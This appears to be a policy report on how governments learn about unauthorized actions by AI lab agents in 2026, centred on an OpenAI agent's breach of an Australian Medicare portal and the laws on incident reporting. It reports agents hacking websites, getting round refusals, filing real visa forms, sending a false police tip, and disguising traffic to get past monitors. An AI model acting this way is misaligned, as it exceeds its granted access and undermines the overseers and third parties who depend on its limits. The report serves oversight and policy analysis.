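Access to models is useful only if the government has people who can understand them. CAISSI, as the centre has been called since the autumn, has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The NSA has far greater resources, but if a lab built a model that could help design a pathogen, the government would depend heavily on CAISSI.

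The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job in April after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, though he had given up his equity in the company to take the post. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has run the centre as acting director, on top of his other duties. In an emergency, a lab would want to know whom to call and whether that person could make a decision, and both are harder to be sure of when the office has a temporary head.

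By August the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations, and members of Congress were asking why. Published results let outsiders compare a lab's claims with an independent test, though some secrecy is reasonable when a report describes how to make a model do something dangerous. During the dispute over Fable 5, the public heard CAISI's opinion of the safeguards only from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to report it favourably.

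In the autumn the White House asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. Critics fear political staff could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center sees a wider shift towards treating model safety as a national security matter decided in secret, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

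The new arrangement has an advantage in emergencies because a tester who finds something alarming can reach the White House without going through several layers of the Commerce Department. But testers may hesitate to report bad news about a company the president likes, or feel pressure to find some about a company he doesn't. Labs may also become more guarded. A lab can show technical staff an unfinished model if it trusts them to judge it on the evidence, but it has less reason to be frank if it expects them to brief its political opponents.

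Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asks what role is left for government testing if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems and hire outside auditors, as the accord encourages. One answer is that government testers can be more independent than auditors the company hires. A company can limit an auditor's access or end the contract, and an auditor who depends on the fee may be reluctant to object. A company can also refuse testing by CAISSI, but it can't hire a more agreeable government tester instead.

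More money and a permanent director would not solve every problem. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. When an agent is asked to book a flight, older methods check only whether it booked the right one. The agent could pass that check despite making a serious mistake along the way, and testers would have to examine every step it took to find the mistake. When an agent works inside a lab, only the lab has a record of those steps.

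## How long did labs take to tell governments about their agents' unauthorized actions?

In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acted without authorization on outside websites and computer systems, mostly during tests. In the best-documented case, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice and at least another four to tell the government.

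The detection delay is the time a lab takes to notice an incident, and the reporting delay is the time it then takes to tell a government. A lab can shorten the detection delay by watching its agents as they work and by searching its logs. A legal deadline or a direct line to the right agency can shorten the reporting delay, but neither helps a lab that hasn't noticed the incident.

### The incidents of 2026

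A blank cell in the table means that published accounts of the incident give no date. The lab may still have told a government privately.

| Incident | When it happened | When the lab noticed | When a government was told | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models in three organizations | From April | | | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini in three companies | May | | | |
| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | From 24 May | Apparently by 21 June | | Early September |
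| Anthropic's test model and 20 visa applications | May and August | | | October |
| OpenAI's agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Anthropic's test model and a false homicide tip | July | Late September | Early October | October |
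| OpenAI's agent and the New South Wales government | Around the start of October | | Within 48 hours | By 6 October |

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack fairly quickly. The attack took place during cybersecurity evaluations in which, OpenAI says, the models had reduced safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was unaware of the attack while it was happening. OpenAI's technical report dates the discovery to 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Senator Richard Blumenthal's letter to Sam Altman (Blumenthal, 2026) says that OpenAI first disclosed its models' role on 21 July. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) says that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face "several weeks later", which is inconsistent with these dates.

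OpenAI may have missed an earlier warning. Fortune reported in September that commentators were asking why the company had not stopped the evaluation after discovering that its agents had built their own message board. If staff saw the board before the attack, they did not grasp what it meant, and better logs alone would not have solved that problem.

The wiki case seems to be the clearest example of a long reporting delay. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on the site, which anyone can edit. According to SiliconANGLE, they first wrote to it on 24 May. On 21 June, the site had visitors from OpenAI's network whose browsing looked human, and the agents stopped editing the next day. Someone at OpenAI therefore probably knew within four weeks. Nolan (2026) adds that unnamed employees told Reuters they had been aware of the agents' activity for weeks. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges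 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), the company publicly acknowledged the activity on 5 September, 76 days after those visits and only after Reuters had reported it.

By contrast, nearly all of the delay over Anthropic's false tip came before the company detected it. A model Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a report of a homicide that had not happened. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected this about two months later, in late September, and told the police in early October. The police criticized both the detection and the reporting.

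In the visa case, the model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. Hoefer says Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government. In both cases, a public body had received the model's messages months before but presumably had no way to tell that an AI model had sent them.

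Less is known about the other two cases. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July and that the earliest dated from April. Willison (2026) notes that a company called Irregular hosted the misconfigured test environment, which gave Claude live internet access during some tests. This may help explain the late detection, because anyone who believed the environment was closed could mistake a successful attack on a real website for a good test result. The Ukrainian outlet bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's seem to have started earlier.

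An average delay calculated from this table would be misleading. OpenAI says it has told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, but only a few of them appear here. The table also omits incidents that no lab has noticed yet, which will have the longest detection delays.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

The Australian case is by far the best documented, because the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from these messages.

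OpenAI had asked an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public models to research spending on medicines. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the national health insurance scheme, Medicare. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent got around the refusals between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

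The agent read public and non-public files and created a small test file on the server. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI says the material included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records.

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs for similar incidents, a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time, the team emailed Services Australia to describe what the model had done and offer a briefing and supporting evidence.

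The detection delay was therefore at most 54 days, and the reporting delay at least 29. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the total that most accounts use. Those 84 days run from 18 June in American time to 10 September in Australian time. The total is 83 days if both dates are in the same country's time.

Two events during the delay made it look worse. In early September Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met Altman in California to discuss working together on advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for at least three weeks by then, though it is unclear whether Altman had. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by a model that people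 did not intend. It released six incident reports with the framework, none of which covered the Medicare breach.

Tom's Hardware attributes the omission to the framework's "Slow Track" for cases that affect third parties, in which OpenAI intends to publish a first notice "as soon as possible". An Australian official, citing news reports, wrote in an email that the limits are six business days for incidents ready for disclosure and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. So the fixed deadlines seem to apply mainly to incidents in which no outsider was harmed. A sensible reason for this is that a public announcement could lead attackers to a flaw the victim has not yet repaired, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim privately.

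### How the warning travelled inside the government

OpenAI sent its email to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, and its staff first saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They started to validate the flaw on Monday, 14 September, and confirmed it the next day. That evening they informed the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national agency for signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and took the portal offline.

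The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until 19 September, nine days after the email. That afternoon, an aide to Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, asked whether Services Australia had contacted the institute, which it had not. The aide wanted the institute involved early the next week because "we will get asked when they were advised". Garrett McDonald, Services Australia's head of information security, replied that his team had concentrated on verifying and fixing the flaw.

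Services Australia had rated the impact as low, and a note to the minister said there were no regulatory implications. This was a reasonable judgement for a cybersecurity team, because the portal held no patient records. But it didn't account for the most unusual fact about the incident, that an AI agent had broken into a government system without being told to. A scale that measures only damage to the victim's data will tend to rank such a case as routine.

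Officials also wanted some control over publication. On 18 September Gallagher's office noticed that OpenAI was disclosing other incidents and asked whether this one would be next. McDonald said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. The portal had been offline for three days by then, so publicity could no longer help anyone attack it. But the agency was still searching its logs and had good reason to finish before giving assurances about what the agent had done.

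Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 24 September, two weeks after the email. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable. Gallagher conceded that her side could have managed the inbox better.

Counts of the websites involved differ. Albanese mentioned three others that the agent might have interacted with, but Marles said those contacts appeared to be entirely normal. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) refers to breaches of at least four government sites, while Information Age later reported access to data on at least five, some of it non-public. The counts probably differ partly because people define a breach differently. For instance, some might include the agent's failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare, while others might not.

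### OpenAI's evidence to the inquiry

OpenAI apologized publicly at the end of September. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that the company would send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Kwon appeared in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that Altman had declined to attend.

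In evidence quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He now thought it "better to inform even with partial information". He explained the choice of inbox when a committee member asked why the company had not gone directly to ministers. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He agreed that this had been a mistake.

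The second reason is easy to believe, because Services Australia's own staff treated the matter the same way. OpenAI had used a channel meant for independent researchers who find flaws, and they usually have no reason to call a minister. But when a company's own agent has exploited the flaw, a government will want to hear from someone with the authority to answer for what the agent did.

Kwon also said that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and keeps them updated, even if it does not fully understand what happened. It monitors models in real time during training, and if one uses the internet in ways it is not supposed to, an alarm sounds and staff can stop the training. He credited this monitoring for OpenAI's warning to the New South Wales government about another hack the week before, which came within 48 hours. That is one case, and the report does not make clear whether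 the 48 hours began with the hack or with its discovery. Still, if the agent's action set off an alarm, OpenAI had reduced its detection delay from weeks to hours or days.

Older incidents are harder to find. OpenAI is reviewing tests back to November 2025, searching about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. The size of this search makes it more plausible that the company had not seen the Medicare breach before August. It also suggests that a small lab might never be able to afford a similar review.

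Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorized contact with Australian government systems. He said Anthropic would tell the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it did find any. The Philadelphia case is roughly consistent with that promise, since Anthropic told the police soon after it detected the tip. But the promise applies only after detection, which took two months in that case.

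### What would earlier notice have changed?

Ministers complained about the delay, but in the published accounts they do not say what the government would have done with an earlier warning. It might have taken the same steps it took in September, when Services Australia confirmed the flaw, took the portal offline and searched its logs for other activity, and Gallagher asked for the data to move to a better-protected government platform.

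If the agency had been told on 12 August, it could probably have done all this about four weeks sooner. The portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI had documented the breach. OpenAI accounted for 29 of those days and Services Australia for five. During that time, anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said in November that the time between detecting a software flaw and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news digest compiled partly by AI.

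The delay seems to have done little damage. Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and there is no public evidence that anyone else exploited the flaw. But OpenAI could not have been sure of that in August, because it had access to its own agent's logs but not the government's. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

Earlier notice of the wiki case might have mattered more. According to Nolan, the agents' behaviour in that case closely resembled what preceded the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI seems to have known about the behaviour 20 days before the attack began. Officials who heard about it in June could have asked whether other tests had the same weakness, though it is far from certain that they would have. OpenAI itself had the information and still failed to prevent the attack.

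### Caution or concealment?

OpenAI has given several explanations for its late disclosures. It said the gap between August and September was due to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It wrote of the wiki case, "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question", and discussed misalignment in research publications. It says it changed its approach this year because such behaviour had begun to affect the outside world. Kwon said the company had been trying to invent a standard for its own voluntary disclosures and should have consulted more people.

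Critics suspect that OpenAI discloses incidents only when it can no longer hide them. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee as telling *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", and asks for a list of all of them. He also cites researchers who believe that OpenAI knew about the wiki by June and cut off the agents' access, and he objects to the company's limits on outside reviewers. Hugging Face had already disclosed the July attack when OpenAI admitted its role.

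The wiki case supports the critics best. Even a company that saw the behaviour purely as a research question might have told the site's owner, whose moderator was deleting thousands of messages. The Medicare case fits their view less well, because OpenAI reported a breach that Australia would probably not have found. The timing still leaves some room for suspicion, because OpenAI sent its email on 9 September, San Francisco time, four days after acknowledging the wiki case and on the same date as letters from Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley. But the security team may have been about to write anyway, and the email may have gone out before either letter arrived.

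Checking the facts justifies a delay of some days, because a hasty notice can misidentify the system the agent entered, and false alarms take up the time of small security teams. OpenAI was also dealing with many incidents at once. But once Services Australia began validating the flaw, it confirmed it in about a day, using OpenAI's description and its own testers. Together, the two organizations could probably have established the facts much faster than OpenAI did alone in August.

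### Australia's response

In early advice sent to Albanese on 12 October, the parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also said companies should be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they let the security agencies see them early. An expert inside the lab could shorten the reporting delay by telling the government without waiting for the company's approval. To shorten the detection delay, the expert would need access to the logs and enough computing power to search them.

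On 10 November, Albanese accepted in full the 18 recommendations of a separate government review. One is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government published the recommendations without the review's findings, so outsiders cannot see what the review concluded about OpenAI's delay or the government's own. The government also plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and will consider a new offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing such harm.

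HeadTopics reports that the agent's breach did not violate any current law, and that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. In the United States, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force have warned labs that they will not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

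Australia has not yet said how long companies will have to report, or whether the period will start with the incident or with its discovery. A three-day limit counted from discovery would have brought the Medicare notice forward by almost four weeks, to mid-August. It would not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery, and it could discourage labs from searching their old logs, since each discovery would create a new duty to report. A limit counted from the incident would encourage labs to search, but it would also put a lab in breach before it knew anything had happened.

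## What must a lab now report, and how fast?

The Super Intelligence Force says that labs must immediately report incidents involving their models, but it has not named a law requiring this. California, New York and the European Union set the deadlines that carry penalties, and most of those deadlines apply only if the incident causes serious harm.

### The task force and its mandate

Jay Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering; Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and was previously a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

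The task force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the federal government's role. Stan counts from 15 October, when the task force held its first formal meeting and adopted its charter, which would make the report due on 12 February 2027. If the 120 days started with Trump's announcement on 4 October, the report would be due on 1 February.

Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the task force is to review incident reporting and recommend improvements within existing law. Clayton's office said the aim is to lead through voluntary standards rather than mandatory federal restrictions.

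### What force does "not optional" have?

Within a week, on 9 October, the task force used much stronger language in response to Anthropic's disclosure that its test models had, among other things, filed visa applications on a live government website. It said that notifying those affected and repairing the harm was "not optional" and was a critical national security obligation. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the task force told all AI developers to report incidents immediately and to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. Clayton also demanded that Anthropic be fully transparent with everyone concerned, including the public. The statement specified no consequences for late reporting.

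A task force cannot create a legal duty without a statute, or a regulation that an agency issues under one, and the statement named neither. Clayton's office coordinates the intelligence agencies and does not regulate private companies. According to the White House's account, the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting six days later.

Clayton's remarks on 17 October left unclear whether labs must report. He said Americans wanted to know that "we're requiring" labs to address any harms, but MeriTalk reports from the same appearance that the task force was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory. He was firmer about AI products that hack websites, saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

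Lacking a statute, the administration plans to hold developers to existing criminal and civil law. Kupor said the task force would work with the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission to do this, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. Legal experts cited there expect this to be difficult because legislators did not write product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind.

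These laws also mostly punish causing harm rather than failing to report it. Prosecutors could investigate the intrusion itself. The FTC could act if a lab had publicly promised to report incidents promptly and then didn't, since that might have deceived its customers. These laws would be harder to use against a lab that reported late but had made no such promise.

Labs still have a practical reason to take the statement seriously. The administration took two of Anthropic's models offline in June with a single letter, and a lab that angers the task force could reasonably fear something similar. Anthropic itself had reported the visa incident to the government. A public rebuke may lead other labs to report sooner, but it may also convince them that volunteering bad news will hurt them.

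### The reporting system

Michael was assigned to turn the demand into a procedure. The White House said the task force would develop ways for labs to give "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It also planned a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, with members from the Justice Department and the FTC.

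This covers more than any existing reporting duty. A jailbreak can be serious without harming anyone, and a theft of model weights may cause no harm until months later. An "early warning" could in principle also cover a dangerous ability that has not yet led to an incident, though the White House did not mention abilities.

On 12 November Michael told the task force about progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, published by CNA. The administration does not appear to have published a draft, so labs do not know which events they will have to report, how many hours they will have, or who will read the reports. If the reports go straight to the law enforcement committee, labs will probably write them with a prosecutor in mind.

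### Who would get liability relief?

In November the task force also recommended that agencies go easier on some companies after cyber incidents. The published accounts disagree about which companies.

Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that, according to an unnamed official, the task force had asked agencies to limit liability for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer. The article says the purpose was to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Officials thought the agencies' old standards for taking action might be out of date and discourage companies from sharing important information. Bloomberg called this a change from the administration's earlier threats of punishment.

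But Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies attacked because AI overwhelmed their defences. The passage he quotes is about organizations that had reasonable protections "only a short time ago". The administration's statement to Reuters likewise mentioned critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and power companies, that fear legal consequences if they come forward.

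The quoted wording is better evidence than an anonymous official's summary, and it supports the narrower reading. Under that reading, the relief protects victims of an attack, so a lab would benefit only if it were hacked. A lab whose own agent had broken into a company would get no relief, even though it knows the most about what happened.

Even the broader version would give labs limited protection, because a federal recommendation does not stop a state attorney general or a private company whose systems an AI agent has damaged from suing. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report records what failed and when engineers knew, which would be as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety researcher.

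The federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gives companies some protection when they share information about cyber threats. At the time of the November meeting, it was due to expire in December. A lab could probably use it to pass on details of a software flaw that its agent had exploited, but it would be much less likely to protect the lab from a claim over the intrusion itself.

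### The October practices

NIST, the NSA and CISA published the most detailed federal advice on 16 October, the day after the task force's first meeting. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. The practices cover preparing for an incident, detecting it, responding to it, recovering from it and reporting it.

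The agencies would like to hear about control incidents. If an agent significantly breaches its operator's limits without being instructed to, that counts as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the lab and involves no hacking. According to National Law Review, the agencies' other examples include moving physical machinery without permission, contacting outsiders and making unauthorized payments.

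A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an agent found a working password for an outside server and a monitor stopped it before it logged in, this would presumably be a near-miss, because the lab's limits held. Near-misses are useful to officials because they happen more often than accidents and can reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it. Hoefer adds that a collection of them can show which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm.

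Three of the ten practices are about reporting:

- The lab notifies everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that it only passed through on the way to its target. It gives their security teams timelines and transcripts.
- In its voluntary reports to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, the lab includes near-misses and concentrates on what the agent did without permission and why.
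- The lab shares details with the public where appropriate, "as early as feasible" in the paraphrase of The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Neither account includes a deadline in hours or days. The practices still put some pressure on a lab to act quickly, since the recommended steps include pausing similar agents and restarting them only when senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. A lab that follows this advice will involve executives early, and they can decide whom to call.

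The co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects in TechRadar (*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*) that the document is written for labs and neglects the organizations their agents break into. He counts roughly 30 unauthorized actions that four labs disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He is right that a hospital or a small software company would find little in the practices about defending itself. But the first reporting practice does ask labs to give victims much of the evidence they would need, though its weakness is that a lab can ignore it.

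### Deadlines in state and EU law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the federal reporting duty of 2024. They must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as one of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
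2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks such as a weapon of mass destruction or an unsupervised cyberattack that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

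New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, its list of reportable incidents largely follows California's, but labs get much less time to report them.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. These include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice adds specific time limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta declined. Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with the Act.

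| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Largely the same as California's | Serious incident |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Time limit | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Under the code: 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
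| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests, but the state may pass reports to the federal government | Broadly similar to California's | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

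The fines in the two states are small for companies of this size. EU fines could be very large, and the European Commission has been able to impose them since August 2026.

All of these time limits start when the lab discovers the incident, so they would not have shortened the 72 days that, by TechRadar's count, Anthropic took to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. If a limit starts only once a lab has confirmed an incident, the lab can delay the deadline by continuing to investigate.

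The July attack on Hugging Face was an early test of these laws. California officials said it did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. That fits the law's text, since nobody was injured. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation after a report.

A high reporting threshold could help a small state office notice the incidents that matter, because it wouldn't receive a report of every odd thing an agent did. But a law that doesn't require labs to report an attack by hundreds of agents on a major technology company gives officials little warning of how such attacks develop.

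Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's law has a different gap. It covers models whose training resources exceed a threshold, but those resources indicate little about what an agent can do with its tools or where it is used. They would instead base coverage on autonomy, tool use and setting. They also warn that the law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. Their criticism matters less for the largest labs, whose newest models presumably exceed the threshold anyway.

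### A test agent in a hospital

Suppose that on the morning of Monday 11 January 2027, a San Francisco lab finds that an agent it was testing entered a New York hospital's network the week before. The agent used an unreleased model. Nobody told it to enter the network, and nobody was hurt.

| Who might expect to hear | By when | Must the lab tell them? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | No fixed date | The October practices ask for it but are voluntary |
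| The Super Intelligence Force | "Immediately" | The task force says so, but names no law |
| CAISSI and the NSA's centre | No fixed date | No |
| New York's new AI office | Thursday 14 January | Only if the agent deceived the lab in the way described above |
| The EU's AI Office | Saturday 16 January | Doubtful |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 26 January | Only if the agent deceived the lab in the way described above |

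The two state laws probably do not apply, because the intrusion injured nobody and was far below the catastrophic threshold. They could apply if the lab's logs showed that the agent had disguised its traffic to get past the monitors. The lab would then have to decide whether this revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. That is hard to judge within 72 hours, and the lab has an interest in concluding that it did not.

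California's 24-hour rule would not help either, because it applies only to critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk. An agent loose in a hospital might well threaten patients' lives if it could reach ventilators or drug pumps, but the event would still have to qualify as a critical safety incident.

In the EU, the code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit best, though it may not apply. The Act mainly covers models on the European market and generally excludes those still in development. Its definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, and a quiet intrusion may have caused none. The case for reporting would be stronger if a hospital in Munich were affected, but a cautious lab would probably notify the AI Office either way, as OpenAI did after the July attack.

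The hospital has its own reporting duties. If the agent exposed the records of 500 or more patients, federal health privacy law gives the hospital up to 60 days from discovery to tell them and the health department. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, a federal rule expected to take effect in early 2027 will also require most larger companies in critical sectors, including healthcare, to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The lab may belong to one of these sectors, information technology, but the rule is written for the organization whose systems were compromised.

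Under that rule, the 72 hours begin when the hospital reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred. If the lab calls on Monday morning and the hospital finds serious disruption that day, the hospital should report to CISA by Thursday. If the lab says nothing, the hospital may never learn of the intrusion, in which case its deadline would never start. The federal government would then depend on the lab to call the hospital, which no reporting law clearly requires.

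Privacy law might add a reporting duty for the lab if the agent had copied patient records into its logs. The lab has no general obligation to report a crime to the police, though actively concealing a federal felony can be an offence.

### A dangerous ability without an incident

Suppose instead that on that Monday the lab's new model produces a workable design for a pathogen in an internal test. The safeguards that would block such an answer are switched off for the test. No agent has escaped and nothing has been stolen.

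None of the incident deadlines applies, because there has been no injury, loss of control or deception. The October practices do not cover the discovery either. The model did what the testers asked, so the discovery was neither a control incident nor a near-miss. The executive order's category of covered frontier models concerns hacking, and a lab can keep its model out of the order's process anyway.

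California law comes closest to requiring a report. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. If the lab assessed the pathogen result as part of that risk, state officials might read about it in March or April, and could pass the summary on to the federal government. But the summary covers risks from the lab's own use of the model, such as the model escaping its controls, so a lab could argue that it need not include what customers might one day do with the model.

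Labs would disclose that information at release. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it deploys a new model. A lab that has signed the EU code sends the AI Office a report on a model's serious risks around the time it puts the model on the market. The EU also requires notice within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 operations in training. From that notice, officials learn that a large model exists, but not what it can do.

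Reporting at release may be soon enough for a product launch, but it is much too late if the danger arises while the model is still inside the lab, for instance because a foreign government steals the weights. It also doesn't cover a model the lab decides never to release, perhaps because of the ability that officials would want to know about.

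## Can officials question the researchers themselves?

If a lab finds a dangerous ability in an internal test and has no duty to report it, the people who ran the test may be the government's best source. Officials can ask to interview them, but researchers can generally refuse, and many have signed confidentiality agreements. Their employer usually decides whom officials meet. Officials can also compel researchers to testify, though testimony is a poor substitute for advice, or recruit them, which takes months.

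### What researchers can add

Much of what researchers know about the next model isn't written down. A researcher who has watched several versions of a model in training may expect it to manage much longer hacking tasks within months, but have no test result to prove it. The Pentagon seems to value such forecasts. The Intercept's *AI giants work hand in hand with the Pentagon* quotes contracts under which labs are to help the department understand the risks of coming models and "avoid strategic surprise".

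Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the reasoning in these contracts dubious. She pointed out that the labs' own models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. That is a good reason not to rely on labs alone for safeguards, but a lab that is careless about containing a model can still know more than anyone else about what the model can do. A bigger problem is that a forecast bought from a company reflects the company's view, and the company wants to impress its customer.

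Researchers can also interpret results. If a model fails a hacking test, officials need to know whether it lacked the skill or a broken tool stopped it. The engineer who set up the test can often tell, but an executive who has read only the summary probably can't. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says METR's proposed method for investigating incidents includes interviewing employees as well as examining transcripts and training conditions.

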